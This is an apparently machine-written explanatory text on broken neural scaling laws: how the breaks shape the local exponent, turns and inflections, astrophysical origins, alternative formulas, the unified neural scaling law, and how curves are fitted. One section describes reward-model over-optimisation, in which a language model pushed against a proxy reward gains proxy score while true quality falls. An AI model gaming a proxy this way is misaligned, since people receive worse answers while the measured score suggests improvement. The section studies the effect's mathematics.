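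### A break is a gradual switch in the local exponent

Subtracting the floor, taking logarithms and writing z for ln x gives

ln(y − a) = ln b − c₀·z − Σ cᵢ·fᵢ·ln(1 + e^((z − ln dᵢ)/fᵢ)).

The function ln(1 + e^u) is called the softplus. It is almost zero when u is well below zero, almost equal to u when u is well above zero, and curves smoothly in between. Each break therefore adds almost nothing until z comes near ln d, and after that it adds a straight line with slope −c.

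Differentiating with respect to z gives the local exponent s, which is positive where error falls:

s = c₀ + Σ cᵢ·σ((ln x − ln dᵢ)/fᵢ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at u = 0. The local exponent of a BNSL therefore starts at c₀ and changes gradually n times. The i-th change shifts the exponent by cᵢ, is halfway complete at x = dᵢ, and spreads over a wider range of x when fᵢ is larger.

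The logistic function σ rises from 0.1 at u = −ln 9 to 0.9 at u = ln 9, so the middle 80 per cent of the switch spans 2·ln 9·f, or about 4.39f, on the ln x axis. Over that span, x grows by a factor of exp(2·ln 9·f) = 81^f.

| Break width f | Growth in x while the switch goes from 10% to 90% | Gap between smooth curve and sharp corner at x = d, if c₁ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.55 times | 1.4% |
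| 0.25 | 3 times | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 6.7% |
| 1 | 81 times | 13% |
| 2 | 6,561 times | 24% |

For example, a break with f = 1 centred at one million parameters is 10 per cent complete at about 111,000 parameters and 90 per cent complete at nine million. Experiments that cover only a hundredfold range would show hardly any straight line on either side of the break.

### The sharp limit and the segments

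As f shrinks towards zero, the switch becomes a sudden jump and the curve becomes two power laws that meet at a corner:

y − a = b·x^(−c₀) for x below d,

y − a = b·d^(−c₀)·(x/d)^(−(c₀ + c₁)) for x above d.

The factor b·d^(−c₀) is the height of the first segment at the corner, so the two segments join without a gap. With more breaks, each segment starts at the height where the previous one ended, and its exponent is the sum of all the c's so far. Caballero and colleagues draw the segments of a three-break curve this way. They note that the method requires subtracting the floor first and works only if the f's are not too large.

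At x = d the bracket equals 2^(−c₁·f), so a smooth curve that steepens passes below the corner by the percentages in the table above. If c₁ is negative, the curve passes above the corner.

Suppose the floor is zero, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, and a break at x = 1 million adds 0.2 to the exponent. The first segment falls to 0.25 at the break. At 100 million, the curve is at 0.063, but extending the first segment in a straight line would give 0.158. Ignoring the break predicts an error about 2.5 times the curve's value after a hundredfold increase in scale, and this ratio keeps growing.

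If two breaks are close together compared with their widths, the segment between them never appears on the curve, and no stretch of the data has the exponent c₀ + c₁. Reading a fitted exponent as a measured slope is therefore unsafe without checking that the breaks are well separated.

### When the curve turns

The local exponent s is the negative slope of y − a on logarithmic axes, so y′ = −s·(y − a)/x. When b is positive, y − a is also positive, so error falls where s is positive, rises where s is negative, and changes direction where s passes through zero.

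| Shape of the error curve | Condition on the exponents |
|---|---|
| falls, then falls more steeply | c₀ > 0 and c₁ > 0 |
| falls, then falls more slowly | c₀ > 0 and c₁ between −c₀ and 0 |
| flat, then falls | c₀ = 0 and c₁ > 0 |
| falls, then rises | c₀ > 0 and c₀ + c₁ < 0 |
| rises, then falls (U-shaped scaling) | c₀ < 0 and c₀ + c₁ > 0 |
| falls, rises, falls (double descent) | c₀ > 0, c₀ + c₁ < 0 and c₀ + c₁ + c₂ > 0 |

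With one break, the local exponent moves in a single direction from c₀ to c₀ + c₁, so it can pass through zero at most once. The curve can therefore have at most one turn. Double descent has two turns, so it needs at least two breaks.

The turn is not necessarily at the break location. For a curve that falls and then rises, solving s = 0 puts the lowest point at

x = d·(c₀/(|c₁| − c₀))^f.

The lowest point is at d only when the rise is as steep as the fall. If error falls with exponent 0.1 and later rises with exponent 0.4, and f = 1, the lowest point is at a quarter of d. Noisy data would have to extend past that point to show the turn, because the curve is nearly flat there.

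Double descent requires the two breaks to be far enough apart for the local exponent to fall below zero between them, in addition to the sign conditions. Suppose the exponent starts at 0.5, the first break lowers it by 1, the second raises it by 1, and both breaks have width f. The lowest local exponent is then 0.5 − tanh(ln(d₂/d₁)/(4f)), which is negative only if d₂ is more than 9^f times d₁. That means more than 9 times d₁ when f = 1, and more than about 1.73 times d₁ when f = 0.25.

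If the breaks are closer than that, the error falls more slowly for a while and then faster again, without rising. Nakkiran and colleagues found such a plateau for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. The peak they found with wrong labels needs a deeper dip in the exponent. The same formula can describe both with different constants.

### When the curve inflects

A curve has an inflection point on linear axes where s′ overtakes s(s + 1), as derived earlier, with s′ the rate at which the local exponent changes per unit of ln x. Putting the logistic switch into that condition gives a simple rule for curves that start flat. With c₀ = 0 and c₁ positive, the curve has an inflection point exactly when f is less than 1, and it lies at

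x = d·((1 − f)/(f·(1 + c₁)))^f.

The width determines whether the curve has an inflection, and the size of c₁ only affects where it is. The shifted version of M3, which starts flat, cannot inflect because it is a one-break BNSL with f = 1, exactly on the boundary for having an inflection.

A curve that is already falling before the break needs a much sharper break to show an inflection. If the exponent goes from 0.1 to 0.3, an inflection appears only when f is below about 0.23. The change in exponent must then go from 10 to 90 per cent complete while x grows by a factor of less than 2.7. Many breaks that are obvious on logarithmic axes are far more gradual.

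### Two curves worked through

A simple curve that turns is

y = x^(−1/2)·(1 + x/10,000).

This is a BNSL with a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 1/2, d = 10,000, f = 1 and c₁ = −1. The exponent starts at 1/2 and ends at −1/2.

| x | Error y | Local exponent s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | −0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.101 | −0.49 |

Error falls to 0.02 at x = 10,000 and then rises in a mirror image of its fall. Someone who measured only up to x = 1,000 would see the exponent drop from 0.49 to 0.41 and might reasonably expect the error to keep falling. The formula would put the error rate above 100 per cent at about x = 100 million, so the rise would have to end in another break before that.

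Multiplying out the bracket gives y = x^(−1/2) + x^(1/2)/10,000, a falling power law plus a rising one. Caballero and colleagues reported in 2026 that the turns in their data always seem to have this form. They point out that this fixes the width f at 1/(c₀ + h), where c₀ is the falling exponent and h is the rising one. A curve that falls and rises with exponents of 1/2 therefore has f = 1. With exponents of 0.1, f = 5, and x would have to grow about 3.5 billion times for the break to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete. If they are right, a sharp minimum can only occur between steep slopes, and the free width in the 2022 equation is unnecessary for this type of turn.

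The second example is the curve used earlier to show that M4 can inflect, y = 1/4 + (1/2)/(1 + x²). In BNSL form it has a = 1/4, b = 1/2, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 2, d = 1 and f = 1/2. The bracketed factor is (1 + x²)^(−1), since 1/f = 2 and c₁·f = 1. As expected for a curve that starts at the guessing level, c₀ is zero and b is that level (3/4) minus the floor (1/4).

The switch runs from x = 1/3, where the local exponent is 0.2, to x = 3, where it is 1.8. This matches the ninefold range in the table for f = 1/2. The inflection formula gives x = (1/3)^(1/2), or 0.58, as before, and the switch is only a quarter complete there. Every M4 curve with k = 1 can be converted in the same way, by setting f = 1/c, so it is a one-break BNSL whose width depends on its exponent.

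### Origins in astrophysics

Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astronomers, who had used smoothly broken power laws for years. A gamma-ray burst is a brief flash of gamma rays from a very distant explosion, and it leaves an afterglow that fades over days or weeks. The brightness often falls as a power law of time and then, after a day or so, as a steeper one. Jóhannesson, Björnsson and Gudmundsson, in *Afterglow Light Curves and Broken Power Laws*, write the brightness F at time t as

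F = F_j·[(t/t_j)^(α₁·n) + (t/t_j)^(α₂·n)]^(−1/n),

where t_j is the time of the break, α₁ and α₂ are the exponents before and after it, and n controls its sharpness. They credit this form to Beuermann, Hessman and colleagues, in *VLT observations of GRB 990510 and its environment*, a study of a burst seen on 10 May 1999. Others simply call it the Beuermann function.

Factoring the first term out of the square bracket gives a one-break BNSL without a floor, with c₀ = α₁, c₁ = α₂ − α₁, d = t_j and f = 1/(n·(α₂ − α₁)). For positive n, this version can only steepen, because the term with the larger exponent eventually dominates. BNSL can also flatten, since c₁ may have either sign.

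Astronomers have usually been cautious about fitting the width of the bend. *Inhomogeneities in the light curves of gamma-ray bursts afterglow* (2018) sets the sharpness to one of five whole numbers between 1 and 7 instead of fitting it. It adds two Beuermann functions together to describe one complicated afterglow.

In afterglow research, the break also has a physical explanation. If the explosion throws its material out in a narrow jet, the light fades faster once the jet has slowed enough for an observer to see its edges. In the simplest jet model, the exponent is 3(p − 1)/4 before the break and p after it, where p describes the energies of the electrons that emit the light.

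In *Optical and Radio Observations of the Afterglow from GRB 990510*, Harrison, Bloom and colleagues fitted the same burst with a slightly different formula, which they said had "no physical significance" but described the data well. The exponent changed from 0.82 to 2.18 at about 1.2 days. An early exponent of 0.82 implies p = 2.1, so the jet model predicts a late exponent of about 2.1, close to the measured 2.18.

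That is much stronger support than a good fit, because the early slope predicted the late one. No comparable theory supports BNSL. Its c₀ and c₁ are separate constants, so the slope before a break does not determine the slope after it.

Caballero and colleagues take their astronomical example from DAMPE, a Chinese-led satellite that counts high-energy particles. In *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum*, Ambrosi, An and colleagues (2017) used about 530 days of its data to measure how the number of cosmic-ray electrons and positrons falls as their energy rises. A smoothly broken power law fitted the data well between 55 GeV and 2.63 TeV (units of particle energy; 1 TeV is 1,000 GeV), while a single power law fitted poorly. The exponent was 3.09 below the break and 3.92 above it, with the break at 0.914 ± 0.098 TeV.

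Adding two constants reduced chi-squared, the measure of misfit, from 70.2 to 23.3, an improvement with a reported significance of 6.6 standard deviations. The smoothness was fixed at 0.1, following earlier work. The fitted range extended to almost three times the break energy, so the slope could be measured on both sides. Ground-based telescopes had already found signs of the same break, but the Fermi satellite had not detected it.

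### The same shape in a formula for fine-tuning

A formula of this type had also appeared in neural network research, though nobody had tested it. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared language models trained only on Python code with models pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on Python. They asked how much extra Python the code-only models would have needed to match the pretrained ones. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of code, this was about a thousand times the fine-tuning data.

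When fine-tuning data was scarce, this "effective data" followed a power law in both model size and the amount of fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues then put that power law into an equation from Kaplan and colleagues that gives loss as a function of model size and data. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, the result has the form

L ≈ (A·N^(−u) + B·N^(−v))^r,

where N is the number of parameters and A and B collect the other constants. Here v is the measured exponent of effective data against model size, 0.38, while u and r come from Kaplan and colleagues. Using their exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data makes u = 0.8 and r = 0.095.

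With those numbers, the loss falls with exponent 0.076 while the model is small and 0.036 once it is large. A model trained from scratch on a fixed amount of code stops improving once it has used up its data, while a pretrained one keeps improving, but more slowly. In the BNSL, c₀ is 0.076, c₁ is −0.04 and f is 1/(u − v), or about 2.4. With that f, N must grow by a factor of about 35,000 for the break to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete. That is more than the four orders of magnitude covered by the model sizes tested, so on a plot the break would look like a slight, steady bend.

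Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that this equation, with a floor added, has the same expressive power as a BNSL with one break. They point out that Hernandez and colleagues mentioned it in passing, did not fit it to any data, and did not notice that it was a smoothly broken power law or consider more than one break. Caballero and colleagues also say that it has a break only in the number of parameters. Strictly, it also has one in the amount of fine-tuning data, because for a fixed N the first term is constant and the loss levels off once the second term becomes small. However, Hernandez and colleagues offered the equation only for the stage where data is scarce, before the loss levels off.

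When r is positive, as it is here, adding two power laws and raising the sum to the power r always gives a curve that flattens on logarithmic axes. This form can't fit a loss that starts to fall faster, which is the kind of break that matters most when people worry about sudden gains in ability. BNSL can, because it allows c₁ to be positive.

### Why enough breaks can fit any smooth curve

Caballero and colleagues remark that a BNSL with enough segments can fit any smooth curve in one variable well. This follows from the formula for the local exponent, in which each break adds one step to a staircase. Any smooth curve that stays above its floor has a local exponent that changes smoothly with ln x, and over a limited range, a staircase with enough small steps can follow that exponent as closely as desired. A BNSL that matches the local exponent throughout the range, and the curve's height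 at one point, matches the whole curve there.

The equation for ln(y − a) is a straight line plus a weighted sum of softplus functions of ln x. This is a small neural network with one hidden layer of n units, and such networks can approximate any continuous function if they have enough units.

A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a curve really consists of power laws joined by breaks. Caballero and colleagues give relatively high probability to the idea that variants of smoothly broken power laws are the "true" form of scaling for many things involving neural networks, perhaps all. No smooth curve could count against that idea unless the number of breaks is limited. In a one-break BNSL, the local exponent moves in one direction only, and symmetrically about d on a logarithmic axis, which real data can easily contradict. Caballero and colleagues' more informative claim is that the number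 of breaks needed is often quite small.

Even with only one break, a smoothly broken power law has six constants. Wei and colleagues tested four sizes of PaLM, which is too few to determine them, so very different curves would pass through all four points.

Even a good fit with the right number of breaks can give misleading constants. Jóhannesson and colleagues simulated 20,000 afterglows from a physical model, so they knew the true value of p for each. Each light curve had about 35 points with small random errors. They fitted the curves with smoothly broken power laws and kept only the fits that passed a quality test, about half of them. In those fits, the value of p calculated from the early slope was on average about 10 per cent too high, and the value from the late slope about 18 per cent too low.

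Part of the bias comes from approximations in the physics that links the slopes to p, and part from the difficulty of locating the break. In one example, fitting a smooth break to the simulated points placed it at about 22 days, which was roughly right, while fitting a sharp break to the same points placed it at about 3 days. The estimated break time depended on how sharp the break was assumed to be.

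Extra breaks can follow noise, as in the afterglow of a gamma-ray burst seen on 29 March 2003. Uemura and colleagues (2003), in *Structure in the early afterglow lightcurve of the gamma-ray burst*, found three breaks in the first half-day, with the exponent changing from 0.74 to 0.95, then to 0.65, then to 1.16. *Early (<0.3 day) R-band light curve of the optical afterglow of GRB030329* presents high-quality measurements from 0.072 to 0.253 days after the burst, a shorter period that includes all three breaks. A single power law with an exponent of 0.891 fitted these measurements well, and adding a break did not improve the fit significantly. A third group's observations did not show the wiggles either.

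## What other formulas let a scaling curve change slope or direction?

The BNSL fits a separate width for each break. Other formulas that can bend or reverse differ mainly in what they assume about that width. Some set it to zero, and others tie it to the change in slope. These formulas can represent fewer curves than the BNSL, but they have fewer constants to estimate, which should help extrapolation if the assumption is right.

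### A sharp corner

The simplest alternative gives breaks no width at all, which is the sharp limit of the BNSL described earlier. With one corner, the formula is

ln(y − a) = ln b − c₀·ln x − c₁·max(0, ln x − ln d).

The last term, called a hinge, is zero below the corner and adds c₁ to the exponent above it. With the floor a and the corner d fixed, the remaining constants ln b, c₀ and c₁ enter linearly, so ordinary least squares finds their best values in one step. A computer can therefore try thousands of corners, fit the lines for each, and keep the corner with the smallest sum of squared errors. A BNSL is harder to fit because f also enters non-linearly.

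The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same search in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It plots the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, against release date, with neither axis logarithmic. This is a trend over time, not a scaling curve. Model size, data, compute and training methods all changed between release dates, so we can't tell from a corner in the line which of them caused it.

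Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 candidate dates for the corner, ignoring those near either end, and the best fit was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The two-segment line scored better than a single straight line on AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra constants.

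The date of the speed-up is much less certain than the speed-up itself. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-segment line had the better AIC in 90 per cent of the samples and the better BIC in about 80 per cent. But the 90 per cent interval for the corner ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the size of the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The analysis did not compare the corner with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to early data and scoring its forecasts for the following six months.

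On three of the measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of coding problems with only five attempts allowed, a single straight line did best. On individual measures, several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well as the best option.

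A later page by Epoch AI follows the same idea. It shows the record rising by 14 points a year since September 2024 and non-reasoning models improving by 6 points a year. A two-segment line cannot describe a jump from one trend to another, because its two parts must meet. If the record passes from one family of models to a faster-improving one, the record's curve has a corner at that point, even if neither family's own trend changes. A scaling curve that mixes networks of different designs can have a corner for the same reason.

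### The sum of two power laws

Error can also have two sources, one that shrinks with scale and one that grows. The part above the floor is then

y − a = b·x^(−c₀) + g·x^h,

where g and h are positive. The curve falls while the first term dominates and rises once the second takes over. To compare this with a BNSL, take the first term outside a bracket:

y − a = b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (g/b)·x^(c₀ + h)).

Now let d be the scale at which the two terms are equal, so that d^(c₀ + h) = b/g. The bracket becomes (1 + (x/d)^(c₀ + h)), raised to the power 1. The BNSL bracket is (1 + (x/d)^(1/f)), raised to the power −c₁·f. The two match if 1/f = c₀ + h and −c₁·f = 1, which gives

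c₁ = −(c₀ + h) and f = 1/|c₁|.

A sum of two power laws is therefore a one-break BNSL in which the change in slope alone determines the width of the break. A larger change gives a sharper break.

The result also holds for a floor, which is a power law with exponent zero. The curve y = a + b·x^(−0.1), plotted without subtracting a, flattens through a break of width 10. By the 81^f rule, x must grow by a factor of about 10^19 to take that break from 10 to 90 per cent complete. No experiment covers such a range, which is one reason floors are hard to estimate.

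Adding reciprocals instead makes the curve steepen. If 1/(y − a) = 1/(b·x^(−c₀)) + 1/(g·x^(−e)), with e > c₀, the same algebra gives c₁ = e − c₀ and f = 1/c₁. M4 with k = 1 is the case where c₀ = 0.

| Formula | Break width f | What the break can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard piecewise line | 0 | anything |
| Sum of two power laws | 1/\|c₁\| | flatten the curve or turn it upwards |
| Sum of reciprocals | 1/\|c₁\| | steepen the curve or turn it downwards |
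| Sum raised to a positive power r (Hernandez and colleagues) | r/\|c₁\| | flatten the curve or turn it upwards |
| BNSL | free | anything |

A sum of power laws with positive coefficients can only bend upwards on logarithmic axes, however many terms it has. It can have a minimum but not a peak, so it cannot describe double descent unless the formula also includes reciprocals of such sums.

Caballero and colleagues observed, but did not derive, that turns always seem to follow this sum. If they do, minima between shallow slopes must be very broad. Suppose error falls with exponent 0.1 and then rises with exponent 0.1. Under the sum, the error above the floor stays within 10 per cent of its minimum until x is 84 times larger or smaller than at the lowest point. Under a BNSL with the same two slopes and f = 0.5, the error leaves that range after a fivefold change in x. A sharp minimum between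 shallow slopes would therefore be evidence against the claim.

### Too much optimisation

Another formula for a curve that reverses comes from research on human feedback. To make a language model more helpful, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model predicts people's preferences imperfectly, pushing too hard eventually makes the answers worse, which is called over-optimisation.

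Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a formula for the turn. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

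They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the horizontal axis shows how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. Let u be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The formulas for the gold reward R are

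R = u·(α − β·u) for best-of-n, and

R = u·(α − β·ln u) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants. R is measured relative to the original model, which scores zero. Higher is better, so a turn from improvement to harm appears as a peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the peak | u = α/(2β) | u = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
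| Where the gain has vanished | twice the u of the peak | about 2.7 times the u of the peak |

Setting the derivative to zero gives these expressions. The caption to the paper's plot of predicted peak scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's location rather than its height.

The best-of-n formula can also be written α·u·(1 − (β/α)·u), where the bracket looks like the one in a BNSL with a minus sign in place of the plus. A BNSL approaches a new power law after its break, but the minus sign makes this formula pass through zero and keep falling, so it has no straight final segment on logarithmic axes.

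Both formulas are related to a more general form that Gao and colleagues also tried, u·(α − β·u^γ). Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n formula. For reinforcement learning, the best fits had small values of γ. As γ shrinks, (u^γ − 1)/γ approaches ln u, so the general form approaches the logarithmic formula, which has one constant fewer. It has an infinite slope at u = 0, which cannot be right. But a version with a finite slope there, using ln(1 + u), extrapolated substantially worse, so Gao and colleagues kept the logarithmic formula.

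The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it matched data collected after it was chosen. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it is about 10. This is a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because u, the square root of the KL divergence, grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They also found that the formula's constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the peak for other sizes.

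*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements of which answers were better, it found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Gao's best-of-n formula is a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, so this does not compare the two formulas.

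*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a scaling curve to the height of the peak. As the number of preference comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A fit using ln M, with the same number of constants, had an R² of 0.990, which is too close to tell which formula is better. Fits using the square root of M, or M, were much worse.

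True quality need not rise and then fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly, and choosing by its scores does no systematic harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others, in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The best-of-n formula can produce all of these shapes if α and β can each be positive or negative, so the formula alone does not require the peak that Gao and colleagues found in their experiments.

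### The unified neural scaling law

Every formula so far has one quantity on the horizontal axis. But developers choose model size, data and training steps together, and the curve for one depends on the values of the others. The unified neural scaling law, or UNSL, by Caballero and colleagues extends the BNSL to several quantities at once. Its formula consists of a few parts combined in two ways.

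The first part is a break in several variables. For a network with N parameters trained on D examples, a one-break version is

K = b·N^(−p)·D^(−q)·(1 + (N^r·D^s/δ)^(1/|φ|))^(−φ).

Here δ sets the location of the break and φ sets its shape. Before the break, log K is a plane in log N and log D, with slopes −p and −q. After the break, it is a plane with a different tilt. The two planes meet along the line N^r·D^s = δ. For a fixed D, the formula is an ordinary one-break BNSL in N whose break location depends on D.

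If r = 1 and s = −1, the break lies at N = δ·D, so ten times as much data moves it to a network ten times as large. The threshold Belkin and colleagues found for digits, at ten parameters per image, moves this way. The exponents r and s also set how much the slopes change at the break, because two tilted planes meet along a single line whose direction depends on the difference between their tilts.

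The constant φ corresponds to c₁·f in the 2022 notation. A sum of two power laws has φ = −1, and a sum of reciprocals has φ = 1.

The second part consists of bottleneck terms, each of which depends on only one quantity. The formula adds them to the joint term:

R = K(N, D) + K(N) + K(D).

With unlimited data, the terms containing D vanish, leaving K(N), the error that a network of size N cannot remove however much data it is trained on. Hestness and colleagues found such a floor for networks of fixed size, and here it becomes a power law in N. An older formula has only the one-variable terms and a constant: y = a + b₁·N^(−c₁) + b₂·D^(−c₂). Rosenfeld and colleagues described it in 2019, and Hoffmann and colleagues later used it for language models.

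The third part is a ceiling, such as the loss of a network that only guesses. UNSL imposes it with the function cap(v, A) = 1/(1/v + 1/A), which is close to v when v is far below A and close to A when v is far above it. For ten equally likely classes, guessing gives a loss of 2.3. With that ceiling, the cap lowers a predicted loss of 23 to 2.09 and a predicted loss of 0.23 to 0.21.

### Opposing terms

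The remaining parts make error rise. The first deals with hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and the spread of the weights at the start. A learning rate that is too low wastes training steps, and one that is too high disrupts learning. UNSL therefore adds a term that is small at low learning rates and grows as a power law until it reaches a ceiling:

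Q = cap(R, a₃) + cap(1/R′, a₄),

where R′ has the same structure as R but its own constants. Below the ceilings this is a falling power law plus a rising one, so the error has a lowest point between them.

As an invented example, suppose the error is (η·T)^(−1/2) + η, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. The best learning rate is (4T)^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 250 steps and 0.01 for 250,000. With the best rate at each number of steps, the error falls from 0.3 to 0.03. With the rate fixed at 0.1, it falls only to about 0.106, and a plot of error against steps would show a floor caused by the badly chosen learning rate.

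The second opposing term deals with overfitting, where a network memorises accidents of its training data. If training passes over the data only once, this term is negligible, but it grows with repeated passes. Putting everything together gives

y = a₀ + cap(Q + cap(1/Q′, a₁), a₂).

The constant a₀ is the overall floor. The term 1/Q′ is the error from overfitting, which rises up to a ceiling a₁. The last ceiling, a₂, applies only to measures with a maximum, such as an error rate. Q′ has the same structure as Q, including its own hyperparameter term, so an unsuitable learning rate can limit overfitting as well as useful learning.

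The ceiling a₁ can lie well above the guessing level, because overfitting can leave a network much worse than guessing. M4 cannot describe such a result. In unusual cases, such as training for very few steps at an extreme learning rate, UNSL needs a second hyperparameter term with its own ceiling.

The formula has 47 constants for three quantities when Q and Q′ each have one hyperparameter term, every optional part is included, and no K contains a break. Each break in a joint term adds five more. Some datasets don't need every part. For example, the overfitting term drops out when training passes over the data only once.

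### Structure against flexibility

Caballero and colleagues tested UNSL on 23 vision tasks and 9 language tasks. They fitted each formula to part of the data and used it to predict held-out points. In the vision tasks, networks pretrained on JFT-300M had to recognise birds, cars or general images from a few labelled examples. The amount of pretraining data and the number of steps varied in all 23, and the number of parameters also varied in two. The language tasks measured either upstream loss or downstream performance.

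The score was the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), which measures the typical size of the relative error, so a score of 0.05 means the predictions are typically off by about 5 per cent. UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of the 23 vision tasks and 8 of the 9 language tasks.

The main alternatives were versions of UNSL with parts removed, labeled A1, A2 and A3. Another, DC, is a 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues for language models that train on the same text repeatedly. In DC, each extra pass over the text helps less than the one before. The last two columns give the RMSLE on two tasks in which three quantities varied.

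| Formula | Contents | Best on vision | Best on language | ImageNet error | Language loss error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | one power law per quantity, adjusted for repeated data | 0 of 23 | 0 of 9 | 0.254 | 0.062 |
| A1 | multivariate breaks only | 2 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| A2 | A1 plus bottleneck terms and a floor | 2 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| A3 | A2 plus ceilings and hyperparameter terms | 5 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
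| UNSL | A3 plus the overfitting term | 14 | 8 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

With an unlimited number of breaks, A1, A2, A3 and UNSL can all express the same curves. A1 can approximate any smooth surface with enough breaks, for the same reason that a BNSL can approximate any smooth curve. UNSL can match any A1 surface because it reduces to A1 when its extra terms are zero. Caballero and colleagues therefore attribute UNSL's better extrapolation to the structure it imposes rather than to greater flexibility.

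That argument overlooks that nobody fits an unlimited number of breaks, and that formulas with the same small number of constants can express different curves. One further experiment partly addresses this problem and also tests the claim about turning points. Caballero and colleagues trained a simple network for one pass over a practically unlimited dataset, varying the learning rate, the spread of the starting weights and the number of steps. They compared UNSL with a version of A2 that had the same number of constants but no opposing terms. On the points used for fitting, the two were nearly equal, with errors of 0.035 and 0.038. On the held-out points, the error was 0.051 for UNSL and 0.081 for the A2 version.

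This is good evidence that the extra structure helps on that dataset, but weaker evidence that all turns follow a sum of power laws, because it compares whole formulas on a single problem. A more direct test would leave the width free at many measured turns and check whether the fitted value matches 1/|c₁|.

Tying the width to the slopes does not always work. For a break between two sloping stretches in a toy learning task called sparse parity, the team found that fixing φ at 1 gave poor fits and extrapolations in one region, while leaving φ free worked well. UNSL therefore keeps the free width for such breaks and uses sums for turns, floors and ceilings.

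The margins in the main benchmark also vary widely. In 8 of the 14 vision wins, UNSL's published error range overlaps the runner-up's. On one bird-recognition task, UNSL's error was 0.0189 and A3's was 0.0190. On another, UNSL's error was 0.0262, nearly twice the plain A1's 0.0139. The language results are clearer, with overlapping ranges in only three of the eight wins. For upstream loss at a constant learning rate, UNSL's error was about a quarter of the next best formula's, for both a transformer (the usual language model design) and a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time.

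Extra structure can therefore help or hurt, and it is most useful when it describes a real limit on the network, such as a fixed supply of data or a learning rate that is too high. A1 has to imitate a floor or a ceiling with ordinary breaks, and data from small networks may contain little information about where those breaks belong. On one commonsense-reasoning task with recurrent networks, A1's error was 0.265, compared with 0.012 for both A2 and UNSL.

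## How are the breaks fitted, and how is their number chosen?

Fitting a BNSL means finding the constants that bring its curve closest to the measured points. No formula gives them directly, so a computer has to search for them. The person fitting the curve must also choose how many breaks to allow, and with only a few points that choice can change the forecast completely.

### The search for the constants

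In 2022, Caballero and colleagues fitted their curves in two steps with SciPy, a Python library for numerical work. The first step, a grid search, tries every combination of candidate values for the constants and keeps the one with the smallest error. The second step, non-linear least squares, starts from that combination and repeatedly adjusts all the constants together until no small change reduces the squared error.

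The second step, least squares, is unreliable alone because the squared error can have many separate low points. A break at one location may fit better than a break slightly to either side but much worse than a break somewhere else. Least squares stops at the nearest low point, so the grid has to start it near the best one. But with ten candidates per constant, the grid has a million combinations for one break and a billion for two.

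### Why the fit and the test treat small errors differently

During fitting, the 2022 procedure compares log(y + 1) for the measured and predicted values, which Caballero and colleagues describe as a numerically stable version of the usual log error. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so adding 1 keeps the search from breaking down when a trial curve gets close to zero. They test extrapolations with RMSLE, which compares log y instead.

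A small change dy shifts ln y by dy/y but ln(y + 1) by only dy/(y + 1), so a small percentage error in the prediction produces a log error y/(y + 1) times as large in the fit as in the test. The table shows this for predictions that are 10 per cent too high.

| True y | Miss in the test, ln y | Miss in the fit, ln(y + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
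| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.001 |

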